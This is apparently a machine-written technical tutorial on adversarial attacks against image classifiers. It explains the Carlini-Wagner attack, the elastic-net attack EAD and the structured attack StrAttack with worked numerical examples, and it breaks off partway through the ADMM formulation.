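# Elastic-net and structured adversarial attacks on image classifiers

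## Adversarial images and how changes to them are measured

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "unicycle". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hard-to-see changes to photographs that the network AlexNet had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every picture in a random sample "ostrich". Random noise reduces accuracy much less. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

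Most attacks (procedures for making such images) spread a small change over the whole picture. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) proposes an elastic-net attack that leaves most pixel values unchanged. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduces StrAttack, which concentrates the change in a few regions. Both methods modify an older attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and both depend on what counts as a small change.

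### What the attacker knows and wants

All three are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the network and its parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how much each output changes when an input value changes slightly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack it, and try the resulting image on the original. An image made to fool one model is said to transfer if it also fools another.

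A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack towards every label and keeping the result closest to the original image. The attack success rate is the share of attempted images that get the intended result. If the target label is "shoe shop", a targeted attack on an image of an ostrich fails if the classifier labels it "vacuum cleaner".

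### Four sizes of a perturbation

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image and the original. It has one number, called an entry, for each colour channel of each pixel. Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Inception v3, the network in many of these experiments, takes images of 299×299 pixels in three colours, so δ has 268,203 entries. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

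Four measures of the size of δ are in common use. L0 is the number of entries that differ from zero. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ordinary Euclidean length), and L∞ is the largest single change. Here are two perturbations of the same L2 size:

| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 10,000 entries by 0.01 | 16 entries by 0.25 |
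| L0 | 10,000 | 16 |
| L1 | 100 | 4 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L∞ | 0.01 | 0.25 |

On the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, the first perturbation changes each affected value by two or three levels and the second by about 64. Both have the same L2 norm, but their L1 norms differ. When k entries change by equal amounts and L2 stays at 1, L1 equals the square root of k, so lowering L1 at a fixed L2 means fewer and larger changes. L1 is therefore a workable substitute for L0, which counts the changed entries and provides no useful gradient for optimisation.

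Rounding limits how thinly a perturbation can be spread across an image. To reach an L2 of 1 by changing all 268,203 entries equally, each would have to change by about 0.0019, just under half a level in an 8-bit file, so rounding would erase the whole perturbation. Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem with their own small perturbations. They solve for continuous values, round to whole levels, repair the attack if necessary by changing one value at a time, and count a success only after rounding. A robustness test that skips rounding can count adversarial images that cannot be stored in an 8-bit file.

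Papers also differ on what L0 counts. Carlini and Wagner normally count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colour channels is. The earlier Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) counts each channel separately, so one pixel can contribute three. The 16 entries in the table could sit in 16 pixels or in as few as 6. The same change to a colour image can therefore have L0 figures that differ by a factor of up to three. Below, L0 counts entries unless pixels are specified.

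### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the attack as a search for the smallest L2 change that gives the image x a chosen label t while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The trouble is the condition on the label. It either holds or fails, so it offers no direction for improvement. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss f that falls gradually as the image approaches the target label, and minimised the two together:

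minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i, the raw score that the network computes before it turns scores into probabilities. The inner difference is the margin by which the best competing label leads the target. Suppose "ostrich" has the highest logit, 9, and the target "unicycle" has 4. Then f is 5, and the optimiser can reduce it by raising the "unicycle" logit or lowering the "ostrich" logit. When κ is 0, the loss reaches its floor of 0 once the two logits are equal. The optimiser can then reduce only the distance term, which shrinks the perturbation. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the true label's lead over the best other label, and the floor is the same.

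The confidence parameter κ lowers the floor of the loss, so with κ at 5 the loss keeps falling until "unicycle" leads by 5. This requires more distortion, but the network misclassifies the resulting image with higher confidence, and such images transfer better to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and found that transfer from one to the other rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. They needed a κ of 40 against a network protected by defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on its own softened output probabilities.

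Carlini and Wagner chose logits over probabilities after comparing seven candidate losses on MNIST, including the same margin computed on probabilities. On the hardest target labels, with the tanh substitution described below, the probability version succeeded for 18% of images and the logit version for all of them. Their explanation is that the target's logit rises roughly in a straight line between the original image and the adversarial one, whereas its probability follows an S-curve that is almost flat at the start. A weight c large enough to start the search on the flat part is far too large on the steep part, where the loss then outweighs the distance term.

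The constant c still has to be chosen for each image. If c is too small, the optimiser stays near the original and never reaches the target, while too large a value causes more distortion than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked above 1. The smallest c that works is a good choice because it gave a distortion within 5% of the best attainable in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The attack looks for this value with a binary search, trying a larger c after a failure and a smaller one after a success. For their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps each. Chen and colleagues used 9 rounds of 1,000, starting from c = 0.001. That is less than a twentieth as many steps, but it probably adds little distortion, since Carlini and Wagner report that 1,000 steps usually came close to the optimum.

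That leaves the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step upsets optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss creates flat spots: once a value has drifted past the limit its gradient is zero, and the search cannot bring it back. Carlini and Wagner instead write the altered image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w, which may take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, and every w gives a valid image.

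The L2 version of this attack made Inception v3 assign a randomly chosen target label to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the model had originally labelled correctly. The mean L2 distortion was 0.96, about the size of the two perturbations in the table.

### Best, average and worst case

Such figures depend heavily on the target label, so Carlini and Wagner report three cases. In the average case, the attacker picks the target at random from the wrong labels. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong label and reports the one that needed the least distortion. In the worst case, the attacker reports the one that needed the most. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion was 1.36 in the best case, 1.76 in the average case and 2.60 in the worst case.

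Because ImageNet has 1,000 labels, Carlini and Wagner approximate the best and worst cases with 100 random labels instead of trying them all, and Chen and colleagues use 9. The minimum distortion over 100 labels tends to be lower than the minimum over 9, and the maximum tends to be higher, so best-case and worst-case figures from the two set-ups are not comparable, even for the same attack on the same network. Average-case figures are safer to compare. Both groups start from correctly classified ImageNet photographs, because an image that the network already gets wrong would count as a distortion of zero in the best case.

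### The iterative fast gradient method and adversarial training

The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the outcome and minimises the size. The fast gradient methods fix the size and push the classifier's error as high as they can. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, move every entry by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the training loss J. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat this in small steps of size α, starting from the original image:

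x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)) )

Here y is the true label, and Clip moves any entry that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. They set α to one level on the 0-to-255 scale and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For a targeted attack, they subtract the gradient for the target label instead. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so an entry that barely affects the label moves as far as one that affects it strongly. As a result, in the ImageNet averages of Chen and colleagues, the L∞ form of this method had a higher L1 distortion than the Carlini-Wagner attack (864 against 232), although its largest change was smaller (0.01 against 0.03).

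The same procedure serves as a defence. Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial images with their correct labels, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the network's parameters θ against that attack. The set of permitted perturbations, S, determines which attacks the network is trained to resist. Mądry and colleagues took S to be all δ whose L∞ size is below a limit, and said that richer notions of visual similarity were an important direction for later work. A network trained this way has no guarantee against a perturbation outside S. The concentrated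 example in the table has an L∞ size of 0.25, which would put it outside most such sets for colour photographs.

### Penalties from regression

The tools for making a perturbation sparse (mostly zeros) come from statistics. In linear regression one predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of predictors and picks the weights z that make the prediction error f(z) small. With many predictors the weights start to fit accidents of the data, so statisticians add a penalty on their size:

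minimise f(z) + λ₁‖z‖₁ + λ₂‖z‖₂²

With only the squared L2 term this is ridge regression, and with only the L1 term it is the lasso. The slope of the squared term, 2λ₂z, shrinks as the weight z approaches zero, so ridge regression leaves many weights tiny but seldom exactly zero. The slope of the L1 term stays at λ₁ however small the weight is. A predictor that reduces the error by less than λ₁ per unit of weight therefore gets a weight of exactly zero and is effectively dropped.

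Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, kept both the L1 and squared L2 penalties. Their elastic net gives sparse weights as the lasso does, but strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together because the squared L2 penalty favours sharing weight between them. If two identical predictors have a total weight of 1, the L1 penalty is 1 whether one has all the weight or each has half, while the squared L2 penalty falls from 1 to ½ when they share it equally. Zou and Hastie recommend the method especially when predictors far outnumber observations, where they found the lasso unsatisfactory. An elastic-net attack applies the same penalty to the entries of δ instead of to regression weights. The grouping result concerns correlated predictors in regression, so it does not imply that an attack will group neighbouring pixels.

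The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006, requires the user to divide the variables into groups beforehand. It penalises the sum of the groups' unsquared L2 lengths. If four entries each change by 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 when all four are in one group and 0.4 when each is in a different group. L1 is 0.4 and L2 is 0.2 either way, so neither depends on where the changes are. The group penalty drives whole groups to zero, as the lasso does with single weights, but the entries in a remaining group can all be non-zero.

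### What is wrong with changing every pixel a little

If the aim is only to fool the classifier unnoticed, there may be nothing wrong with spreading small changes across the whole image. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation of why this works so well. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε·m·n. With 268,203 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of one level out of 255, the score moves by more than 10. How far this explains real networks is disputed. The explanation assumes that a network is linear near an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found more non-linearity along the fast gradient direction than along random ones. The attacks work regardless, and Carlini and Wagner could give ImageNet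 photographs any label they liked by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

Adversarial changes spread across many pixels partly because of how their size is measured. Under L∞, once one entry has changed by ε, changing all the others by ε does not increase the distance. Under squared L2, a change of 0.01 adds only 0.0001, so an optimiser will make thousands of such changes even if each one helps only a little. The classifier can also be fooled by changing far fewer pixels. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs their L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. On ImageNet it reached random target labels with a mean L0 of 410, in images of 89,401 pixels.

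Chen and colleagues' main objection to L2 and L∞ as measures of robustness is that testing only spread-out perturbations leaves a whole kind of adversarial image untried. Xu and colleagues object that spread-out changes give little hint of which parts of a picture mattered. When they divided a photograph of an ostrich into blocks of 13×13 pixels, they found that the Carlini-Wagner attack had changed almost every block. They consider attacks that change one or a few pixels by a large amount no better, since either kind of change can become visible. Some attackers have to concentrate their changes because they can alter only part of the image. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their own attack, which could change every pixel, with one by Sharif and colleagues on face recognition, which could change only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames but could change those a lot.

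So how much of an image does an attack need to touch, and what penalty would make an optimiser leave the rest alone?

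## Making a sparse perturbation with combined L1 and L2 penalties

The elastic-net attack, EAD, keeps the loss function of the Carlini-Wagner attack and adds an L1 penalty to its distance term. Chen and colleagues write x₀ for the original image and x for the altered one, so that δ = x − x₀, and solve

minimise c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every entry of x between 0 and 1

The target label t and the constant c are as before. The only new constant is β, the weight on the L1 distortion, which is 0.001 in most of the paper's experiments. An untargeted attack uses the untargeted version of the loss and is otherwise the same.

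If β is 0, the L1 term disappears and EAD's objective becomes the Carlini-Wagner objective, but the two attacks still use different optimisers. The optimisers performed similarly on this shared problem in a test on 1,000 MNIST digits with random target labels. EAD's reached a mean L2 distortion of 1.953, and Carlini and Wagner's reached 1.972.

### Why the L1 term leaves entries unchanged

Suppose that the loss falls in a straight line, by g for every unit by which one entry rises. Raising the entry by d then lowers the loss term by c·g·d and adds βd + d² to the distortion. For positive g, the total is smallest at

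d = (c·g − β) / 2 if c·g is greater than β, and d = 0 otherwise

When β = 0, the change to an entry is d = c·g/2, which is zero only if the entry has no effect on the loss. In a trained network nearly every entry has some effect, so an attack with only the squared L2 penalty changes nearly every entry. With the L1 term, an entry changes only if c times its effect is greater than β. The lasso applies the same kind of threshold to regression weights.

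Take three entries, and suppose that f has to fall by 5 for the attack to succeed. Raising the entries by one unit would lower f by 10, 8 and 2 respectively. These are the cheapest successful changes under three penalties:

| Penalty | Changes to the three entries | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 only | 0.298, 0.238, 0.060 | 0.595 | 0.386 |
| Both, with β = 0.5 | 0.329, 0.213, 0 | 0.543 | 0.392 |
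| L1 only | 0.500, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With only the squared L2 penalty, the perturbation changes all three entries in proportion to their effect. Adding an L1 penalty leaves the entry with the least effect unchanged and raises L2 by less than 2%. The L1 weight β is far higher here than in practice because the example is so small.

The last row helps show why the L2 term is useful. Under L1 alone, each additional unit of change adds the same penalty however far the entry has already moved, so the solution with the smallest penalty pushes the most effective entry to the end of the pixel range before changing the next one. If two entries had effects of 10 and 9.9, the first would receive the whole change, and a slight shift in the gradient could move it all to the second. With the squared term, each further unit adds a larger penalty than the one before, so two such entries would end up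 with nearly equal changes. The squared term also limits the largest single change, which is 0.329 in the second row and 0.5 in the third.

The elastic-net routine in CDM (2025), a statistics package for R, also produces exact zeros through the L1 penalty alone. It subtracts the L1 weight from the size of a value, replaces any negative result with zero, and then divides by one plus twice the L2 weight. The division scales the remaining values but cannot make them zero.

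### One step of the algorithm

Chen and colleagues drop Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution and search over the pixel values directly, with the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). ISTA splits the objective into a smooth part, for which it uses the gradient, and the L1 penalty, which has a corner at zero and so no gradient there. The smooth part is

g(x) = c · f(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

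which is the whole Carlini-Wagner objective. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step of size α on g, giving provisional pixel values z. It then applies soft thresholding to each entry i, measuring the change from the original image:

- if zᵢ is above x₀ᵢ by more than β, the new value is zᵢ − β, or 1 if that is smaller
- if zᵢ is within β of x₀ᵢ, the new value is x₀ᵢ
- if zᵢ is below x₀ᵢ by more than β, the new value is zᵢ + β, or 0 if that is larger

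Here is one such step on five entries, with β at 0.05:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After the gradient step | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Provisional change | +0.01 | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| After soft thresholding | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Remaining change | 0 | +0.07 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.02 |

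Entries 1 and 3 had moved by less than 0.05, so they return to exactly their original values. The other three move 0.05 back towards the original. This would leave entry 5 at 1.05, outside the permitted range, so it is set to 1.00. Three of the five entries still differ from the original, and the L1 size of the change has halved from 0.48 to 0.24.

An implementation should subtract before it clips. If the code clipped entry 5 to 1.00 before thresholding, the entry would change by only 0.02, and the threshold would erase that change. Entries near black or white would then stay unchanged however strongly the gradient pushed them.

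An entry that the threshold has reset can still change if a later gradient step moves it by more than β. But small steps do not add up. If each gradient step moves the entry by 0.01, the threshold returns it to its original value every time.

ISTA can be slow, so Chen and colleagues use its accelerated form, FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. It takes the gradient at a point y that lies a little further along in the direction of recent movement:

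y⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + k/(k + 3) · (x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾)

The momentum factor is 0 at the first iteration, k = 0. It reaches 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.9 at k = 27, and is close to 1 by the end of the run. For convex problems, FISTA has a proven convergence rate that no method using only gradients can improve on by more than a constant factor. A neural network's loss is not convex, so here the acceleration is a sensible heuristic without that guarantee. The candidate adversarial image is always x, because the extrapolated point y can leave the pixel range or differ from the original image in entries where x does not.

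### Searching for c and choosing the final image

With nine values of c and 1,000 iterations for each, the attack computes 9,000 gradients for one image and one target. *ead.py* (Araujo, 2019), a version of EAD for the AdverTorch library, multiplies c by ten after each failure until one value succeeds. It then tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If the first success comes at c = 1, the search has used four of its nine rounds (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1), and the other five narrow the gap between failure and success from 0.9 to about 0.03.

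Implementations differ in where each round begins. Araujo's code returns to the original image for every new value of c. Torchattacks, another third-party collection of attacks, sets the starting image once before the search, so each later round begins where the previous one ended. After a success, the next round uses a smaller c and starts from an image that already fools the classifier. With identical settings, the two versions can produce different perturbations when the loss is non-convex.

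At every iteration, the attack checks whether the classifier gives x the target label. It keeps the least distorted success, measured by either the elastic-net distortion or L1 alone, so the result may not be the last iterate. In both ports, the target label must lead by the confidence margin κ for an image to count as a success. Neither port rounds pixel values to whole levels before this check, so the tester has to round them and run the classifier again.

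Chen and colleagues suggest in the notes to their code that users who are short of time fix c at one large value and skip the search. This cuts the computation to a ninth. Judging by Carlini and Wagner's findings on oversized values of c, it will also increase the distortion, so images made this way are unsuitable for estimating how small a successful perturbation can be.

### The step size missing from the threshold

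The formula for soft thresholding has a complication that affects what β means. To see it, write λ for the L1 weight that someone actually wants, so that the problem is to minimise g(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖₁. A standard proximal step (a gradient step followed by an exact treatment of the penalty) chooses each new entry x to minimise

(1/2α)(x − z)² + λ|x − x₀|

where z is the value after the gradient step. The first term keeps x near z, and does so more tightly when the step size α is small. Multiplying everything by α does not move the minimum, and gives

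½(x − z)² + αλ|x − x₀|

The solution is soft thresholding with a threshold of αλ. The threshold includes the step size because a smaller gradient step moves the entry less, so the penalty should pull it back less. The elastic-net operator in ProxTorch, a general-purpose library of proximal operators, takes the step size as an argument.

Chen and colleagues use β alone as the threshold. Their proof that the algorithm solves the stated problem minimises ½(x − z)² + β|x − x₀|, with no α in it, and then applies the answer to a gradient step of size α. The two fit together only when α is 1, whereas in the experiments α starts at 0.01. Setting αλ equal to β gives the L1 weight that the algorithm in effect applies:

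λ = β/α

At the published starting values, β/α is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, which is a hundred times the weight β written in the objective. An entry that has settled at a changed value gives the same result. In each iteration, the gradient step moves the entry outwards by α times the slope of g and the threshold moves it back by β, so the two cancel only when the slope is β/α.

The effective weight also rises during a run, because the step size falls. Chen and colleagues describe the fall as a square-root decay from 0.01. Both Torchattacks and Araujo implement it by multiplying 0.01 by the square root of the share of iterations still to come, and both use β alone as the threshold, as in the published formula. Torchattacks has defaults of β = 0.001 and 100 iterations, while Araujo's are β = 0.01 and 10,000. With the ports' decay rule, the effective weights come out as follows:

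| β | Iterations | Effective L1 weight at the first step | At the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (Torchattacks default) | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 (published experiments) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 (Araujo's default) | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

So two people who each run "EAD with default settings" may apply L1 weights that differ tenfold at the start and a hundredfold at the end. Changing the learning rate has a similar effect. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example command for EAD with a learning rate of 0.001. If the threshold is β alone, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 without changing β multiplies the effective L1 weight by ten.

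The published adversarial images are still valid, because one can check whether the classifier gives a finished image the target label, and measure its distortion, regardless of how it was made. But β can't be read as the weight in the objective, and its value can't be safely carried from one implementation to another. A programmer who corrects the threshold to αβ but keeps β at 0.001 will get something very close to the plain Carlini-Wagner attack. By the one-entry formula, a true L1 weight of 0.001 reduces a change by only 0.0005, about an eighth of one level in an 8-bit file. A weight of 0.1 reduces it by 0.05, or nearly 13 levels. Reproducing the published sparsity with a correct threshold would mean starting with a weight of around 0.1 and probably going higher.

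The missing factor can also waste rounds of the search over c. At the first iteration the image is still the original, so the squared L2 term has no slope, and an entry moves by α·c times its effect on the loss. The entry stays changed only if this move is larger than β. With c at 0.001, α at 0.01 and β at 0.001, a unit change in the entry would have to shift the logit margin by more than 100. If no entry changes, the second iteration starts from the same image with a smaller step, and the round ends with the original image. With αβ as the threshold, a shift of more than 1 would be enough. The waste may not matter much on MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner found that values of c below 0.1 rarely worked, but it is a good reason to start from a larger c when there is time for only a few rounds.

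The search and the choice of the final image use different L1 weights. The elastic-net selection rule compares candidates by β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with β as written. On MNIST at β = 0.001, the average L1 norm of 17.4 adds about 0.017 to that sum, while the squared L2 norm adds about 4. In practice, the rule picks the candidate with the smallest L2 norm from a search that used a much heavier L1 weight to produce sparse perturbations.

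### Why the tanh substitution does not give the same result

A simpler approach is to keep Carlini and Wagner's optimiser and add β‖x − x₀‖₁ to its objective. Chen and colleagues tried this, keeping the tanh substitution and Adam, a gradient method that adjusts the step size separately for each variable. It fooled the classifier just as often, but changing β hardly affected the L1 size of the perturbation. AdaGrad, RMSProp and plain gradient descent did no better.

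They attribute this to the corner in the absolute value function at zero. On either side of zero, the L1 penalty has a constant slope of β or −β, so a gradient method approaches zero in steps of fixed length and usually jumps over it. If an entry has changed by 0.004 and the penalty moves it by 0.003 per step, it goes to 0.001, then −0.002, then back to 0.001, and never rests at zero. Soft thresholding by 0.003 would instead take it to 0.001 and then to exactly 0. Adam makes the problem worse because it scales up the steps of variables with small gradients. The tanh substitution also rules out soft thresholding, because the optimiser searches over w while the penalty applies to the distance between ½(tanh(w) + 1) and the original pixel, so the simple subtraction rule no longer holds.

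The comparison covers MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32×32 pixels with ten labels. These are the mean L1 distortions for random target labels, with EAD's image chosen by the elastic-net rule:

| β | MNIST, tanh with Adam | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, tanh with Adam | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 | 13.62 | 13.39 |
| 0.00001 | 22.66 | 22.60 | 13.43 | 12.24 |
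| 0.0001 | 23.11 | 20.98 | 13.64 | 10.40 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 17.40 | 13.35 | 8.18 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 | 11.51 | 8.11 |

On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered EAD's L1 distortion by 40% and the tanh version's by less than 1%. The small fluctuations in the tanh version's results are probably due to the random choice of targets. In the best case, its L1 distortion falls steadily from 13.93 to 12.98. Chen and colleagues also call the tanh version insensitive to β on CIFAR-10, but its average L1 distortion there fell by 15%.

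Most of the gap between the tanh version and EAD disappears once their L1 weights roughly match, so the optimiser explains only part of it. The tanh version takes its gradient from the objective as written, so its L1 weight is β. EAD's is β/α, which is at least a hundred times larger, so the two entries in each row belong to quite different problems. A fairer comparison sets the tanh version at β = 0.01 beside EAD at β = 0.0001, where EAD's effective weight starts at 0.01 and rises to about 0.3. The L1 is then 22.27 for the tanh version and 20.98 for EAD on MNIST, and 11.51 and 10.40 on CIFAR-10. If EAD's β is 0.00001 instead, its effective weight is between 0.001 and 0.03, and its L1 is higher than the tanh version's on both datasets (22.60 and 12.24).

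Even with an exact optimiser, the MNIST results should have changed little. A true L1 weight of 0.01 reduces each changed entry by at most about 0.005 before c adjusts. With no L1 penalty, the average MNIST perturbation has the same L1 and L2 norms as one that changes 130 entries by 0.17 each, so the reduction is about 3%. The average CIFAR-10 perturbation matches one that changes about 1,200 entries by 0.011 each, so the same weight removes nearly half. This fits the tanh columns, which change noticeably on CIFAR-10 but barely on MNIST.

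The argument about jumping over zero still holds, and only the thresholding method returns entries that are exactly unchanged. But the MNIST figures are weak evidence for this argument, because they would look much the same if the tanh optimiser were working properly on a nearly negligible penalty. A clean test would run both methods with the same true L1 weight, either by using αβ as EAD's threshold or by raising β in the tanh version well past 0.01, where Chen and colleagues stopped.

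### "Total variation" and the position of the changes

Chen and colleagues say that L1 measures the "total variation" of the perturbation, meaning the sum of the absolute changes over all entries. This can mislead readers who know image processing, where total variation usually means the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for an image made of smooth patches.

The L1 size of a perturbation does not depend on where the changed pixels are, but its total variation, in the image-processing sense, does. Suppose an attack raises 16 pixels of a greyscale image by 0.25. The L1 size is 4 and the squared L2 size is 1. If the pixels form a 4×4 block, the perturbation jumps by 0.25 across the 16 pixel edges around the block, so its total variation is also 4. If no two of the pixels touch, each has four such edges and the total variation is 16. EAD's penalty is therefore the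 same for the block and the scattered pixels, and the positions of the changed pixels depend only on where the classifier's loss responds most.

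## Confining a perturbation to a few regions

StrAttack makes the position of a change matter by dividing the image into blocks and penalising each block that contains a change. Xu and colleagues form the blocks by sliding a square mask over the perturbation. The mask is r pixels wide and high, covers all the colour channels, and moves S pixels at a time (the stride). The entries under the mask at each stop make up one group, so an image of W×H pixels has P×Q groups, with

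P = (W − r)/S + 1 and Q = (H − r)/S + 1

If the stride equals the mask size, the groups tile the image without overlapping. The main experiments use these tilings:

| Dataset | Image | Mask and stride | Groups | Entries per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 2×2, stride 2 | 14×14 = 196 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 2×2, stride 2 | 16×16 = 256 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 299×299, colour | 13×13, stride 13 | 23×23 = 529 | 507 |

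The penalty is the one from the group lasso, the sum of the groups' unsquared L2 lengths:

g(δ) = Σ ‖δ_G‖₂, summed over all groups G

In the earlier example, 16 pixels of a greyscale image each rise by 0.25. If the image is divided into 2×2 groups and these pixels fall in 16 different groups, the change in each group has a length of 0.25 and the penalty is 4, the same as L1. If the pixels instead form a 4×4 block aligned with the grid, they fill four groups, the change in each has a length of 0.5, and the penalty is 2.

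The penalty depends on how the block lines up with the groups. Moving the same block one pixel down and one pixel to the right makes it touch nine groups and raises the penalty to 2.91. However, the penalty would still be 2 if the four full groups were in the four corners of the image. It favours few groups, whether or not they are neighbours, so if an attack changes a connected region larger than the mask, the cause is the classifier and the image.

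The mask should also divide the image exactly. Many classifiers take images of 224×224 pixels, where 13×13 masks cover only 221 rows and columns. *StrAttack*, the code that Xu, Liu and colleagues released with their paper, rounds the number of groups down and leaves the remaining strip without a group penalty. The attack can change pixels in that strip at a lower penalty than anywhere else. A mask of 14×14 or 16×16 pixels avoids this.

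### The objective

The full problem is

minimise c · f(x₀ + δ, t) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ · g(δ), with every entry of x₀ + δ between 0 and 1, and no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute value

Here f is the Carlini-Wagner loss, γ is the weight on the overall distortion and τ is the weight on the group penalty. Unlike EAD and the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, StrAttack also limits the L∞ size of the perturbation to ε. The released code sets ε to 0.5, half the pixel range. That limit is loose for photographs but probably not for MNIST, where StrAttack's average L∞ in the worst case is exactly 0.5.

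Removing the group penalty and the L∞ limit and setting γ to 1 gives the Carlini-Wagner problem. Replacing the squared L2 term with an elastic net then gives EAD's problem. On greyscale images, shrinking the mask to a single pixel is another way to reach EAD's problem. Each group then has one entry, whose L2 length is its absolute value, so the group penalty becomes an L1 penalty and τ takes the place of β. On colour images, a one-pixel mask groups each pixel's three channels, so the penalty favours changing few pixels, however many of their channels change. Only the problems are equivalent, because the attacks use different optimisers.

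The rule for which groups change resembles EAD's rule for entries. Suppose again that the loss falls in a straight line, and let the vector g hold the effects of one group's entries, meaning how much a unit rise in each would lower f. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the best change to that group is

δ_G = (1 − τ / (c‖g‖₂)) · c·g / (2γ) if c‖g‖₂ is greater than τ, and 0 otherwise

For a group with one entry, γ = 1 and τ = β, this reduces to the earlier formula (c·g − β)/2. Whether a larger group passes the threshold depends on the combined length of its effects. Four entries with effects of 2 each have a length of 4, as does a group with one effect of 4 and three of 0. Both groups would therefore pass the same threshold, whereas an L1 penalty would favour the single strong entry.

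The length also grows with the number of entries. If every entry has the same effect, the length is 3.5 times that effect for a 2×2 colour group and 22.5 times for a 13×13 one. Enlarging the mask without raising τ therefore weakens the group penalty, because almost any large group will pass.

### Why Adam and FISTA do not fit

Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which relies on gradients, but the group penalty is not differentiable where a whole group is zero. Gradient methods tend to overshoot such points, as they do with L1. Xu and colleagues add that even a subgradient, the usual substitute, is hard to obtain when groups overlap.

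FISTA, the optimiser in EAD, handles the corners of a penalty exactly, but it must account for the penalty and the limits on pixel values in a single calculation. EAD's penalty treats each entry separately, so the attack can subtract the threshold and then clip the pixel value. With a group penalty, the entries affect one another, and shrinking then clipping can give the wrong answer. Suppose that a gradient step proposes changes of 0.30 and 0.40 to a group of two entries, that the threshold is 0.1, and that the second pixel can rise by only 0.20 before reaching white. Shrinking the group and then clipping gives 0.24 and 0.20, whereas the exact answer is about 0.225 and 0.20. Limiting the second entry reduces the group's norm, which makes the penalty shrink the first entry more.

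The joint calculation is a convex problem that a numerical routine could solve, so Xu and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they call it impossible. However, the attack would have to run that routine inside every iteration.

### Splitting the problem with ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers, ADMM, avoids the joint calculation by giving each difficult term its own copy of the perturbation and then making the copies agree. StrAttack has four copies:

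minimise c · f(x₀ + z, t) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ · g(y) + h(w), with δ = z, y = z and w = z

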